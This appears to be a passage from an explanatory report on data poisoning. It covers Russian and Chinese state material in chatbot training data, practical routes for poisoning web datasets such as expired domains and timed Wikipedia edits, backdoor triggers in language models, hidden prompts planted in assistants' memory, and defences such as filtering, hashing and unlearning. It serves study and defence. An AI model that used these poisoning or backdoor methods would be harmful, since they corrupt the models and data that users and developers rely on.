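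A simple safeguard may have weakened the attempts. Bursztein advises developers to limit how much of the training data a small group of users can supply. Suppose Gmail users have labelled 1,000 copies of a message, 900 of them as spam. If a spammer's 50 accounts each mark 100 copies as "not spam", the share labelled spam falls from 90% to 15% (900/6,000). If the filter counts only one report per account, it falls only to 86% (900/1,050), and the spammer would need more than 800 accounts to push it below half. Spammers can buy accounts on black markets, so a limit makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

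Bursztein also counts rating abuse as data poisoning. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to drag down CNN's app in the app stores. He does not say that any model learned from those ratings, so this may have been just vote-rigging.

### The Pravda network and the chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It is unrelated to the newspaper Pravda. The Decoder notes that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which made observers wonder whom the sites were for. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites were aimed at the programs that collect text for language models, and named the practice "LLM grooming".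 Its researchers described this only as a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard's statement, which Meduza (2025) quotes, refers to the "retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning text that a chatbot looks up while answering. Much of the public discussion instead treated the result as a case of poisoned training data.

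Two later audits found much less disinformation than NewsGuard had. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from two countries, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support the false claim, and most of the others described the claim as unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim.

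In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested 300 answers about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% cited sources that he attributes to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. However, only two links led to the Pravda network.

### Why a repeated claim does not prove poisoned training

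A chatbot connected to a search engine can repeat an article it found seconds earlier, with no change to its parameters. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters and ranked himself first on his own website. Leading chatbots repeated this less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, the speed suggests live search rather than training, because developers don't normally retrain and release a model within a day. A link to a Pravda page in an answer also suggests search, because a model that answers from its parameters alone doesn't consult any page.

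Even if a model learned a false claim in training, it may not have learned it from Pravda. The network copies its stories from other outlets, so the model could have learned the claim from the original article. Tracing the claim to Pravda would require switching off the search function and comparing the model with one trained on the same data minus the Pravda pages, which outsiders can't do with a commercial chatbot.

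Alyukov and colleagues attribute the answers they saw to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. All 34 references to Pravda came in answers to narrow questions that matched stories on its sites. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced 96 of the answers, none of which referred to Pravda. They argue that grooming would have produced references to Pravda across all kinds of question.

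That last step is doubtful, because poisoned training data should also have most effect where little clean text contradicts it, as with a rare payment code or trigger phrase. Either cause could therefore be expected to produce a narrow pattern. Data voids also do not rule out manipulation, because someone can fill a void on purpose. The audit gives good reason to think that search produced the Pravda links, but it provides less evidence about the 17 answers that supported a false claim without using a Pravda link to do so. Its sample was also small, with four chatbots tested on a single day. Maristany de las Casas concludes that outsiders have too little access to data to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

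### Propaganda that did reach the training data

Researchers can examine a model more thoroughly when its parameters are public. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it could complete the rest. A model that reproduces a long, specific passage was almost certainly trained on it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) compares the results with the contents of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take training text.

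| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Did Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state outlet RT on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network | Pages without any text in those checked | No |
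| A press release from Chinese state television on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |
| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable, since most pages are newer than the model's data |

The Glassbridge articles load through a script that Common Crawl's program does not run, so the archive stored empty pages. The archive held many pages from the Russian news site, but Llama showed no trace of them, perhaps because Meta had filtered them out. A page's presence in Common Crawl therefore does not prove that a model learned from it, and 40,000 pages are very few in an archive that adds about two billion every month. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised". This is fair for RT in the sense that its article entered the training data, but for Pravda it is still only a suspicion.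 A model's ability to complete an article from its first sentence also does not show that it asserts the article's claims when someone asks about them.

Pravda material could also reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to posts. A developer who blocks every Pravda site may still train on a Wikipedia article that relies on one.

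The best evidence that coordinated text changes models' output comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared a public training dataset with news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. It found long matching passages in 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of them in the dataset.

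To measure the effect, the researchers trained Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, further on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so the same number of articles might have less effect on a model trained on more Chinese text.

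For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. When given the first half of a phrase typical of Chinese state media, the models completed it 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Waight and colleagues also had nine people blindly compare answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language also tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. The researchers admit that each result could have another explanation, and they base their conclusion on the results taken together. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete the state-media phrases substantially more often than the models in the paper.

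Waight and colleagues say the mechanism resembles data poisoning but believe the influence has so far been unintentional. The governments wrote for human readers, and developers collected the text because it was free. By this report's definitions, the data is corrupted rather than poisoned, but any government that reads the paper can learn that the method works.

### When reliable sources withdraw

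Training data can also become more one-sided when other sources disappear. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for pages from state-funded media in FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text for training language models. Among the English pages they found, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

This change came mostly from the loss of independent public broadcasters rather than a flood of propaganda. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying the shares shows that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the collection, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the steep change since 2024 to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. Such blocking has the same effect as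 deleting records from a training set, although nobody meant to mislead a model.

The classification exaggerates the trend somewhat because the researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the US broadcaster Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. The problem is more serious in languages with little text online. In the multilingual version of the collection, state media supply 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets.

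Some developers already try to keep one-sided text out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual language model whose developers filter Russian-language text by topic. The paper argues that Russian law suppresses one side of subjects such as the war in Ukraine, so an unfiltered sample would present the official view as a consensus.

### How outsiders can alter a web dataset

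By 2023, many papers had studied what poisoned data can do, but few had studied how an attacker would get it into a dataset of hundreds of millions of web pages or images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two ways to do this.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the pictures from those addresses. If a domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture under the old caption. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought several such domains, returned an error message instead of a picture, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. On their own computers, they then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model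 on the result. The model misclassified the picture they had chosen to target in 60% of cases.

The other way exploits the fixed schedule on which Wikipedia publishes copies of itself. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who knows when the copying program will reach an article can edit it just before. The false text then stays in that copy permanently.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks in which someone had bought a domain and replaced its pictures. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one domain with both a new owner and new pictures, but the owner was a speculator who served advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. However, they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains in that dataset whose pictures had changed, so they could have missed a small attack.

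Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted the recommended checks, which use a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, to detect whether a downloaded file has changed. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes, and control of at least 0.01% of each was for sale for $1,000 or less. The checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as resized pictures, which gives developers a reason not to use them. And they don't detect false information that was already on a page when the dataset's maker collected it.

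*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem. It examines the parts of web pages where any visitor can post, such as comment sections, which an attacker can use without owning a website or outwitting Wikipedia's volunteers. The researchers also developed HalfLife, a method that estimates whether planted text would survive the crawling and filtering that come before training, which earlier studies had mostly ignored. They conclude that the route is feasible, but they demonstrated it themselves and do not report an actual attack.

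### The campaigns of 2026

Some people poison data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain, a project that started around the beginning of 2026, serves false material to the programs that collect training text. Citing a source of the technology site The Register, Futurism reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit forum about data poisoning, founded in January, had 46,000 followers by August.

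*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of such protests, counts 151 data-poisoning actions and 64 actions that involve "tarpits", tools that trap data-collecting programs in generated pages. The study examines the text that three of these tools produce, which, according to the study, nobody had measured before. It does not measure whether this text gets into training sets or changes the models trained on it, and neither Futurism nor TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports any measured effect. TechRadar notes that AI companies filter and review their data before using it.

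The campaigners' best-known success is an AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo that falsely said Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such summaries draw on pages the search engine has just found, so the case resembles the hot-dog championship and is not evidence that the model itself changed, although AdNews presents it as poisoning.

To make models worse in general, the campaigners would need to poison a very large amount of text, because general damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data. The English part of FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens. Even 0.1% of that would be 15 billion tokens, or nearly nine million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A few hundred documents can be enough to teach a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger, but the campaigners would have to agree on one rule and repeat it, because a mass of unrelated falsehoods doesn't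 teach such a rule. Poison Fountain's output is also public, so a developer can collect samples and build a filter.

### Labellers, suppliers and insiders

An attacker with direct access to training data doesn't need these indirect methods. In the gift-card example, 32 altered labels in an archive of 100,000 payments were enough to create a gap, and an employee could make those changes in minutes. A contractor who labels cases for a bank could do the same if the bank gives that contractor every case of one kind. A data seller can alter the data before delivery, and the buyer may have no original to compare it with.

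These routes are plausible, but public accounts of them are mostly warnings. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, describes official concern about commercial and open-source data in defence systems and cites 2025 guidance that agencies should verify where data comes from, but it names no poisoned defence system. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* mentions insiders only in general terms.

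ITPro's one detailed case from 2026 is a form of prompt injection, not training data poisoning. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in links that offered to summarise a page with an AI assistant. The prompts were instructions to remember a brand as a trusted source, and they targeted the notes that an assistant keeps about its user.

### Banks and forecasters

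None of these documented cases involves a bank's fraud detector or a forecasting model in use. ITPro warns that poisoned data could upset supply-chain forecasts and stop production lines, and TechRadar mentions banks as attractive targets, but neither names a company that this has happened to. The losses in the section on fraud come from a simulation.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. A successful attack on a bank's fraud detector looks like an ordinary missed fraud, and the false label that caused it is "legitimate", so the bank can't tell the two apart from its records. To prove poisoning, the bank would have to keep the old training data, find the suspicious records, and show that a model trained without them decides differently. Frequent retraining makes this harder, because the poisoned model may be replaced before anyone investigates. A bank that did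 find proof would have little reason to reveal it to customers or other fraudsters.

Suppose, for illustration, that a bank recognises one poisoning attack in five and that one in ten of those becomes public. Each attack then has a 2% chance of becoming public. If 20 banks had suffered one attack each, the chance of no public reports would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If half of all attacks became public, that chance would be about one in a million. How strongly a lack of reports suggests a lack of attacks therefore depends almost entirely on how often victims notice attacks and disclose them, and nobody has measured either. A lack of reports isn't evidence of hidden attacks either, since banks that had never been attacked would have nothing to report.

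## How can poisoned data be found and its effects removed?

Every defence against poisoning relies on something the attacker has presumably left intact, such as the majority of the records, a few examples checked by an expert, or an old copy of the archive. A defence usually fails if the attacker has corrupted that too, or if clean data looks just like poisoned data.

### Removing unusual records

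The simplest filters delete the records that lie farthest from the others in their class, on the assumption that poison looks unusual. This works against crude attacks, such as fraud records with absurd amounts. It hardly helped in the simulated bank attack, where the thefts imitated the victims' normal payments. It also does little against a false link between two common features, because each record may look ordinary and only the frequency of the combinations is wrong.

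Filters of this kind can also delete genuine examples of rare dangers. Suppose a bank's archive contains 99,000 honest payments and 1,000 frauds, and the filter deletes the most unusual 1% of all records. If a fraud is 20 times as likely to be deleted as an honest payment, the filter deletes about 832 honest payments and 168 frauds. The bank loses 17% of its fraud examples, probably including the strangest ones, even if nobody has poisoned the data.

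### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice and colleagues, whose label-flipping attack raised error rates up to sixfold, also proposed a defence against it. For each training record, the defence finds the k most similar records. It then gives the record the most common label among these neighbours if at least a share η of them have it. The defence relies on attackers flipping labels far from the decision boundary, where flips do the most damage and nearly all neighbours still have correct labels.

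With 20% of the labels flipped, the defence brought the error rate back to about what it was without poisoning on the breast-cancer and spam data, and almost to that level on the handwritten digits. It worked best with η at 0.5, the lowest value, because higher values left more false labels in place. Without an attack, it made the classifier slightly worse. The researchers chose k using 100 trusted examples that the attacker could not alter.

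In their three datasets, the smaller class made up 37% to 48% of the examples. The same rule could do great harm in fraud data. For example, the attacker has left only 42% of the gift-card purchases with a true fraud probability of 0.70 labelled "fraud". Most neighbours of each such purchase are therefore labelled "legitimate", so with a large k the defence would relabel the remaining frauds as legitimate too and complete the attack. Even in a clean archive, it would erase the fraud labels from any kind of payment that is fraudulent less than half the time, although a bank may want to check payments with a fraud probability of only 5%.

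### Comparing records with verified examples

Many newer filters compare the data with a set of examples known to be clean. Such a set is hard to obtain for clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples have correct labels. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such images, and evidence that several of these filters fail when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set is poisoned.

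Their own filter, SAGE, needs far fewer verified examples, but some of them must be confirmed poison. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, it used 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different image collection turns every picture into a list of numbers. SAGE then computes a poison score for each unverified image i:

score(i) = [sum of e^(τ × sim(i, j)) over verified poisons j] / [sum of e^(τ × sim(i, j)) over all verified examples j]

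Here sim is the similarity between two images' lists, with a maximum of 1, and τ sets how strongly the closest examples dominate the score. SAGE deletes images that score 0.5 or more. With τ = 13, an image whose similarity is 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean examples scores 0.83. If its similarity to the poisons is 0.7 instead, it scores 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

Han and colleagues planted 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, using three clean-label attacks that each target a single test image. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images. It deleted between 769 and 995 images in total, so 35% to 51% of the deleted images were harmless. The next table compares SAGE with three other filters against gradient matching, an attack that alters images so that training on them moves the model's parameters in a direction the attacker chose.

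| Filter | Images deleted | Poisons found (of 500) | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

The last two columns may not reflect the effect of filtering alone. Deep k-NN left more than 90% of the poisoned images in place, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy fell by almost five points, although the filter deleted less than 0.5% of the images. Such a small deletion can hardly explain either change, so the researchers may have trained the models differently after filtering. The number of poisoned images found is therefore better evidence that SAGE works than the attack success rate is.

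SAGE was weaker against four clean-label backdoors, cutting their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. Another filter, FLARE, cut them to 5–10% but deleted so much data that the models' accuracy fell to about 50%. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only half of the poisoned data.

The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE deleted about 200 clean images when Han's team picked the examples evenly from all classes, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the team picked them at random. A bank would therefore need verified examples of many kinds of honest payment, though SAGE has so far been tested only on images. The team also did not test SAGE against an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could vary the poisoned examples so that finding two of them would not reveal the rest.

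### Trimmed regression

Instead of cleaning the data before training, a developer can fit the model and remove suspicious records at the same time. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) proposed such a method for linear regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, two years before the study of subpopulation attacks. Given N readings, of which the defender believes n are genuine, it looks for the line and the n readings that together make this sum as small as possible:

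sum of (reading − line)² over the n readings kept

Trying every set of n readings would take too long, so the method fits a line, keeps the n readings closest to it, fits a new line to those, and repeats until the set no longer changes. TimeGuard, the forecasting defence, also starts with the data that looks most trustworthy.

The researchers tested the method on data about drug doses, loans and house prices, with up to a fifth of the points poisoned, and report that it withstood every attack they tried. The method assumes that genuine points follow one line more closely than poisoned points do. Paudice and colleagues point out that the defender also has to estimate the number of poisoned points beforehand. Too low an estimate leaves poison in, and too high an estimate removes genuine data.

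Trimming can succeed or fail for the shop that sells 100 units a day. If only the figure for day 10 is false, at 130, it lies furthest from the first fitted line. Trimming removes it, and the forecast for day 20 returns from 127 to 100. Suppose instead that the figures for days 8, 9 and 10 are all 130, and the shop correctly sets the method to drop three readings.

| Round | Days left out of the fit | Slope per day | Forecast for day 20 |
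|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.82 | 164 |
| 2 | 6, 7 and 8 | 3.93 | 168 |
| 3 | 5, 6 and 7 | 4.21 | 175 |

After the third round, the set stays the same. The method has discarded three genuine days, kept all three false ones and made the forecast worse. The false readings pulled the fitted line so far towards themselves that genuine readings in the middle looked more suspicious than they did. The seven genuine days would fit a flat line perfectly, so the shop could find them by restarting from different random subsets and keeping the best fit. Restarts would not help if the attacker had spread small changes over all ten days.

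### Votes among separately trained models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2021) limit the damage from poisoned data without trying to identify it. They divide the training data into many separate groups, train one model on each, and have the models vote on every new case. Each record influences only one model, so an attacker who adds a record can change at most one vote on any case.

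Suppose 1,000 models vote on a payment, and 700 choose "fraud" and 300 "legitimate". Each model that switches from "fraud" to "legitimate" reduces the 400-vote lead by two, so an attacker has to change 200 votes to produce a tie and 201 to reverse the result. If the leading class has A votes and the next has B, the decision is safe as long as fewer than (A − B)/2 votes change, whatever the poisoned records look like.

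What counts as one change depends on how the developer forms the groups. Levine and Feizi assign each record to a group by hashing its contents, so adding or deleting a record affects only one group. Altering a record can change its hash and move it to another group, which counts as one deletion and one addition. In the example, the guarantee then covers only about 100 altered records. If the hash depends only on the features, a record whose label is flipped stays in its group, and the flip counts as one change.

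Splitting the data this way lowers accuracy, since each model learns from only a small part of it. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, at least half of the test images were safe against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, at least half were safe against only nine added images, and the 50 models together reached about 70% accuracy. A single network trained on all the data reached about 95% in the SAGE experiments, which used 500 poisoned images.

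Dividing the training data among many models that vote reduces accuracy most on rare cases. If a bank divides 100,000 payments among 1,000 models, each model gets about 100. If 80 of those payments are gift-card frauds, at least 920 models will train on none, and most of those will probably vote "legitimate" on the next one. The guarantee covers only the stability of the vote, so it would then protect a wrong decision.

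### Provenance records and hashes

Hashes can also reveal changes to stored records, because nobody can feasibly construct a different archive with the same hash. A bank can hash each month's records when it stores them, then hash them again before every training run and check that the two hashes match.

An employee who can edit both the archive and the list of hashes can change a label and then replace the stored hash with the new one, so the comparison will not detect the change. The bank should therefore keep the list where the people who handle the data cannot change it, or have someone else sign it digitally.

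In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* together with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to check hashes when they store and transfer data, to sign approved changes, and to keep a log of data sources in which entries can be added but not changed. For datasets collected from the web, it recommends that publishers supply hashes for users to check when they download the files.

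A correct hash and a complete history don't show that a record was true when someone collected it. A fraudulent transaction that a bank stored as legitimate because nobody disputed it can have both. But a good history makes repair easier. If a bank learns that one contractor sold false labels, it can find every record the contractor handled. If it also kept dated copies of the data, it can restore the version from before the contract began.

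### Tracing the records behind an error

Investigators can start from a wrong decision and look for the training records that caused it. They could remove each record in turn, retrain the model and measure how much the decision changes, but this takes far too long for a large archive. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining, by combining how each record shifts the model's parameters with how those parameters affect the decision. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses this kind of tracing to find poisoned data before removing its effects.

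A single poisoned record can look harmless. Together, the 50 payments with the code "K7" lower the score of an obvious fraud from 0.90 to 0.09, but removing one and retraining raises it only from 0.090 to 0.092, because the other 49 support the same false rule. The 50 payments would still rank high in a search for the cause of the low score, since payments without the code have no direct effect on the code's weight.

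Removing whole groups of records gives a clearer result. If all 50 records came from one supplier, a model trained without that supplier's data would give the fraud its original score of 0.90. A bank with 20 suppliers would need 20 extra training runs to check them all, which is practical for most fraud detectors but not for a large language model.

### Why partial removal may not be enough

Retraining without the poison is the most reliable repair if the bank has found nearly all of it. Suppose the bank finds 45 of the 50 records that contain the code and retrains without them. The remaining five still lower the score of an obvious fraud to 0.47, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the fraud passes.

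*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel and others, 2024) found the same problem. The researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not eliminate the harm. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the parameters that matter most to the known poison, removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poison was known. SSD could do better than retraining because retraining learns from the undiscovered 90% again. But dampening parameters also damages the model's other abilities. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reports an average accuracy loss of 5.68% with SSD and 1.41% with an improved version.

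If a bank that finds false labels can establish the truth, it should correct them instead of deleting the records. Of 100 gift-card purchases with a true fraud probability of 70%, the attacker has relabelled 28 of the 70 frauds as legitimate. Deleting these 28 records leaves 42 frauds among 72 purchases, or 58%, whereas correcting them restores the 70%. For purchases with a true probability of 60%, deletion gives 47%, and the model would still approve them.

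### Further training on clean data

A repair that takes less computing time is to continue training the model on data without the poison. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) compared this with seven other machine unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned from certain records. The researchers gave every method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing time of the original training.

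Further clean training worked well against poison meant to lower accuracy in general. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after this attack.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further clean training | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, an unlearning method | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

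Further training on clean data usually failed against targeted attacks, but the model's general accuracy stayed high, so the repair would have appeared successful in an ordinary test. Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. Poison moves the parameters further than the same number of clean examples does, so a short repair may end too early. It also moves them in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, as with the weight of the code "K7".

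### What machine unlearning achieves

None of the eight methods matched retraining against every attack. Gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to increase the loss on the poisoned examples, had the most uneven results. It reduced the effect of targeted poison in an image network but not in the language model GPT-2. After gradient ascent, the networks in the table were no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes.

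The way researchers measure a repair can also make it look better than it is. They usually use the model's loss to infer whether a record was in the training data, and most of the methods passed this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then added random noise to 1.5% of the training examples and checked whether the repaired model still responded to that particular noise. No method removed every trace from both the image network and GPT-2 on this second test.

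Other tests confirm that the results depend on the kind of poison. *MUBox* (2025) found that results varied widely between attacks and settings, even when the model's owner knew which data was poisoned. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) trained a model on data in which every comment about LGBTQ groups was labelled "normal", so the model systematically missed toxic comments about them. Four repair methods, including further training, kept the model accurate on other comments but corrected this error only modestly.

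Results are better when the labels are wrong by accident and the goal is only to regain accuracy. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, tested five unlearning methods on Food-101N, a collection of 310,000 food photographs with about 20% wrong labels. Retraining without the mislabelled photographs raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.2% and took 422 minutes. One of the five methods, which gives those photographs new random labels and trains the model for ten more rounds, reached 73.1% in 41 minutes. In their tests on smaller images, finding only some of the errors also helped, and accuracy rose with the share found. They did not test what happens when a filter wrongly flags correct labels.

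The same study reports that deleting flagged images lowered accuracy when the images showed things outside the model's ten classes. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.0% when such images made up 60% of the data, and from 89.3% to 75.6% when half of them were replaced by ordinary label errors. A drop is plausible, because a picture can be useful even if its label is not, but the size of the reported drops is doubtful. Deletion left about 20,000 correctly labelled images in both cases, so the two retrained models should have had similar accuracy.

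### When unlearning redirects a backdoor

Gradient ascent can also leave a backdoor in place but change its effect. Suppose a model sorts news into four topics, and a trigger makes it answer "sport". On articles with the trigger, gradient ascent lowers the score for "sport" and raises the scores of the other topics, with the most probable of them rising fastest. The model may then classify every article with the trigger as "business". A test that only counts articles wrongly classified as sport would miss these new errors. Similarly, in a fraud detector with two classes, a code that used to get every payment containing it approved might instead get them all blocked.

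*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) describes a method meant to make a model ignore the trigger. The method adds the suspected trigger to copies of clean texts and trains the model to give the same answer to each text with and without it. It also penalises large changes to the model's parameters.

Chapagain and colleagues tested their method on five language models, three datasets and three attacks. They compared each treated model's accuracy on texts containing the trigger with that of a model retrained on clean data. In 30 of the 45 combinations, their method came closer to the retrained model's accuracy than the best older method did. In one case, it reduced the gap from 12.1 to 0.4 percentage points. But when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, one model's accuracy on news stayed 32 percentage points below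 the retrained model's. In more than half of the combinations, the older methods sent fewer texts to the attacker's chosen class than the new method did. The new method also has to work out the trigger from poisoned examples found by a filter, and the researchers did not measure how many such examples the filter missed.

An attacker can misuse unlearning. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the training data contains both a backdoor and extra examples that suppress it. The backdoor has no effect until the developer deletes the extra examples at someone's request. A developer who must honour deletion requests should therefore test the model again after carrying them out.

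### Checks for fraud and forecasting teams

A team can run several useful checks without knowing whether or how someone has attacked its data.

| Check | Failure it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate random unflagged payments of each kind | Frauds that both the training and the test labels record as legitimate | Very rare frauds |
| Score the same verified frauds with every new model | Slow drift caused by retraining on missed frauds | New kinds of fraud |
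| Compare the share of fraud labels by payment type, labeller and month | One-sided label flips by an employee or contractor | Small changes spread over many groups |
| Retrain without each data source in turn | A rule that depends on one source | Poison that came through several sources |
| Compare hashes with copies stored elsewhere | Changes to stored records | Records that were false from the start |
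| Refit the forecast without the newest readings | A trend that depends on one or two readings | Small changes to many readings |
| Compare the series with a second source | Falsified readings | Errors that both sources share |
| Work out what past forecasts cost in practice | Small errors at expensive hours | A backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared |

Testing recall by class works only if the test labels are right. Investigating a random sample of unflagged payments corrects this weakness, but the bank has to sample each kind of payment separately. If 2% of unflagged gift-card purchases are fraud, investigating 150 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fraudulent purchase. If the bank samples all unflagged payments together and gift cards make up 1% of them, it needs to investigate about 15,000 payments for the same chance of finding a fraudulent gift-card purchase.

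For the second check, the bank should record each fraud's score as well as whether the fraud is caught. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, a fall in the score from 0.053 to 0.049 let a €1,500 transfer through. A chart of the scores could have shown a decline before they crossed the threshold.

The shop can refit its forecast in seconds. Without the last day's sales, the forecast for day 20 drops from 127 to 100. A large genuine order could raise the forecast in the same way, so someone still has to look up what the shop sold that day.
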